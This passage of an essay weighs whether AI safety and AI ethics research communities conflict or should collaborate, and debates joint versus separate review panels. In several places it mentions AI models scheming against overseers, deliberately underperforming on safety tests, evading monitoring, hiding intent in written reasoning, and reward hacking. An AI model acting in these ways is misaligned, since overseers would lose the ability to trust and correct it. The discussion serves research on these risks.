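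The argument is stronger for political attention. A legislature has time for only so many bills, and Bristow and colleagues explain how talk of extinction can help companies appear to welcome regulation while avoiding rules on the products they already sell. But the two groups support many of the same policies, so attention to one can sometimes help the other.

Safety researchers also reply that the risk is not negligible, since AI is improving unpredictably and nobody knows how to guarantee that its goals are compatible with ours. Critics often call this speculation. Jha and colleagues answer that predicting how a deployed system will affect society is speculative too, so the two differ only in degree. That is fair, but how speculative a prediction is matters a lot when deciding how to spend money.

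### Is ethical criticism too vague to build?

The other argument, the Scoping Argument, is a criticism of AI ethics. Calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right, but an engineer can't tell from them what to change in a model or its training.

One reply is that many of the remedies aren't meant for engineers. Ethics researchers often recommend regulation, or giving the people affected a say in a system's design. The right remedy may also be not to sell the product. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported racial bias in commercial facial recognition software, including IBM's. IBM abandoned its facial recognition products in 2020, though not necessarily because of that study. Ethics research can also be precise, since bias of this kind can be measured.

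Technical papers can be vague too. Smart and colleagues found that those on value alignment rarely define values. Still, the objection has some force when ethicists want a developer to change a particular model, because they then need to say what would count as an improvement.

### Can helping one kind of alignment harm another?

Jha and colleagues make a more fundamental objection to joining the communities. If their goals conflict, more contact will not remove the conflict. The argument runs as follows:

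1. Each threat model, or account of where harm comes from, calls for particular interventions.
2. Takeover Avoidance is about harm from systems that are too competent. Social Judiciousness is often about harm from systems that are not competent enough, such as a policing model that has learned biased associations.
3. Some interventions reduce the second kind of harm by making a system more competent.
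4. The same intervention can therefore help with Social Judiciousness and make Takeover Avoidance harder.

Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. Reducing hallucination means less misinformation, but a more accurate model might also understand its own situation better, which could help it scheme against its overseers or deliberately do badly on safety tests.

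Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes a false assumption in 10% of the steps of a plan, and any such mistake ruins the plan. It will complete a ten-step plan about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the error rate falls to 2%, it will succeed about 82% of the time. This makes the model more useful for tasks such as booking a holiday, but also more dangerous if it tries to evade monitoring.

But the outcome depends on how developers reduce hallucination. If they train the model to output "I don't know" in the other 8% of cases, it misleads people just as rarely, but it still cannot complete those steps, and its success rate stays at about 35%. Premise 3 therefore holds for only some methods. Jha and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models hallucinated more than GPT-4.5, and use this to show that a model can improve at mathematics while becoming less truthful. If competence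 can rise along with hallucination, reducing hallucination need not always increase competence.

A better example is training a model so that the reasoning it writes out before answering never looks undesirable. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 report from OpenAI that this apparent improvement can cause a model "to hide its intent". The danger comes directly from the training, so the example requires no assumption about what more accurate models might do.

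#### Conflict, or different priorities?

Jha and colleagues reject the view that all these concerns belong to a single concept of alignment, arguing that no single ideal can unite two goals if an intervention advances one and sets back the other. This does not follow. A drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys, yet both effects matter to a patient's health. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a goal that could play the role health plays here. On this account, research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI. They call the account simple and appealing, but argue that it is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. It still shows that a single goal can contain trade-offs.

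The disagreements are surely partly about how likely an AI takeover is, although another view is that they are purely about values. Jha and colleagues reject that view, arguing that almost nobody wants a takeover, so people who give it low priority must think it implausible. This goes too far, because someone could believe that a takeover is possible and still think we owe more to people whom AI is harming now.

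The most serious alternative is that the goals conflict only occasionally. Jha and colleagues accept that filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models could serve several ideals at once, but argue that outside evaluators might test for the wrong thing, such as whether a model can copy itself when the pressing concern is demographic bias. But testing for bias doesn't make a model better at copying itself. The two tests compete for the evaluators' time, so the example shows different priorities, not conflicting goals.

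Jha and colleagues ask anyone who believes that the ideals broadly agree to provide positive arguments, but anyone who thinks that conflict is common should provide them too. They suggest measuring how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase capabilities relevant to scheming. Until somebody does this, their argument shows that conflicts are possible, and probably that some are real, but not that they are frequent enough to keep whole communities apart.

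### Joint panels or separate reviewers?

Researchers have drawn opposite recommendations from the same co-authorship study. Roytburg and Miller want conferences to create joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, and to have mixed panels review the results. They also want shared benchmarks, which might test whether a model both resists jailbreaks and treats demographic groups fairly. Jha and colleagues call plans for unification premature and recommend separate submission tracks, each with its own reviewers.

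| Proposal | What it assumes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tracks and mixed panels | Researchers stay apart mainly because they rarely meet, and outsiders notice faults that specialists miss | Mixed panels find more serious errors than specialist panels do in the same papers |
| Separate tracks and reviewers | Judging a paper requires specialist knowledge, and outsiders mistake a different goal for bad work | Specialists find more errors, or outsiders reject papers that later hold up |
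| Shared benchmarks | The same test can measure both kinds of harm fairly | Results reveal trade-offs that separate tests had missed |

A high rate of in-group co-authorship fits both of the first two proposals, because people who rarely write together may lack either contact or common expertise. A conference could compare the proposals by sending a random sample of papers to both kinds of panel. It should not judge joint tracks by whether co-authorship rises, because if the rules require people from both sides to write together, co-authorship will rise even if the papers are poor.

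The proposals are also more compatible than they look. An editor could send a paper on deceptive AI to two safety specialists and one social scientist, and ask the social scientist to review only the claims about how people would use the system. A shared benchmark could test Jha and colleagues' argument by showing whether a method that reduced misinformation also made a model better at scheming. It would have to report each score separately, because a combined score would hide this effect.

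The evidence doesn't justify merging the communities or separating them further. Joint projects on problems that both groups already study take fewer resources than a merger and are easier to abandon if they fail. Bristow and colleagues suggest that people who disagree could first identify the factual claims they disagree about, then test them together.

### When does specialisation become isolation?

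Separation can be healthy. Nobody can read everything, and an expert on jailbreaks may not miss anything by never reading about hospital algorithms. Close communities also work quickly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he knows is much easier than vetting a stranger.

Isolation does harm when researchers repeat work others have already done, or don't hear about mistakes others have found. Transformer gives a possible example of each. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability research keep reinventing existing methods. A group of researchers has also warned that studies of scheming AI may repeat the errors of ape-language research 50 years ago, when scientists read too much into what the animals did.

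The first example is a complaint that gives no count, and the second warns of what might happen. Neither is about failing to read ethicists. They suggest that safety researchers may lose at least as much by ignoring linguists and psychologists as by ignoring ethicists, and joint safety and ethics panels would not necessarily fix that.

To measure duplicated work, researchers could collect pairs of papers, one from each field, that propose nearly the same method under different names, and count how often the later paper fails to cite the earlier one. They would need to compare that rate with the rate for pairs within each field, because people also overlook earlier work in their own specialism. To measure missed corrections, they could track how long a flaw known in one literature takes to become known in the other.

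Length bias in reward models, which safety researchers would call reward hacking, would be a good test of whether the separation between preference and objective alignment is harmful. The different names matter little if preference-tuning and safety researchers use each other's solutions, but the separation is harmful if one group is still struggling with a problem that the other solved years ago.
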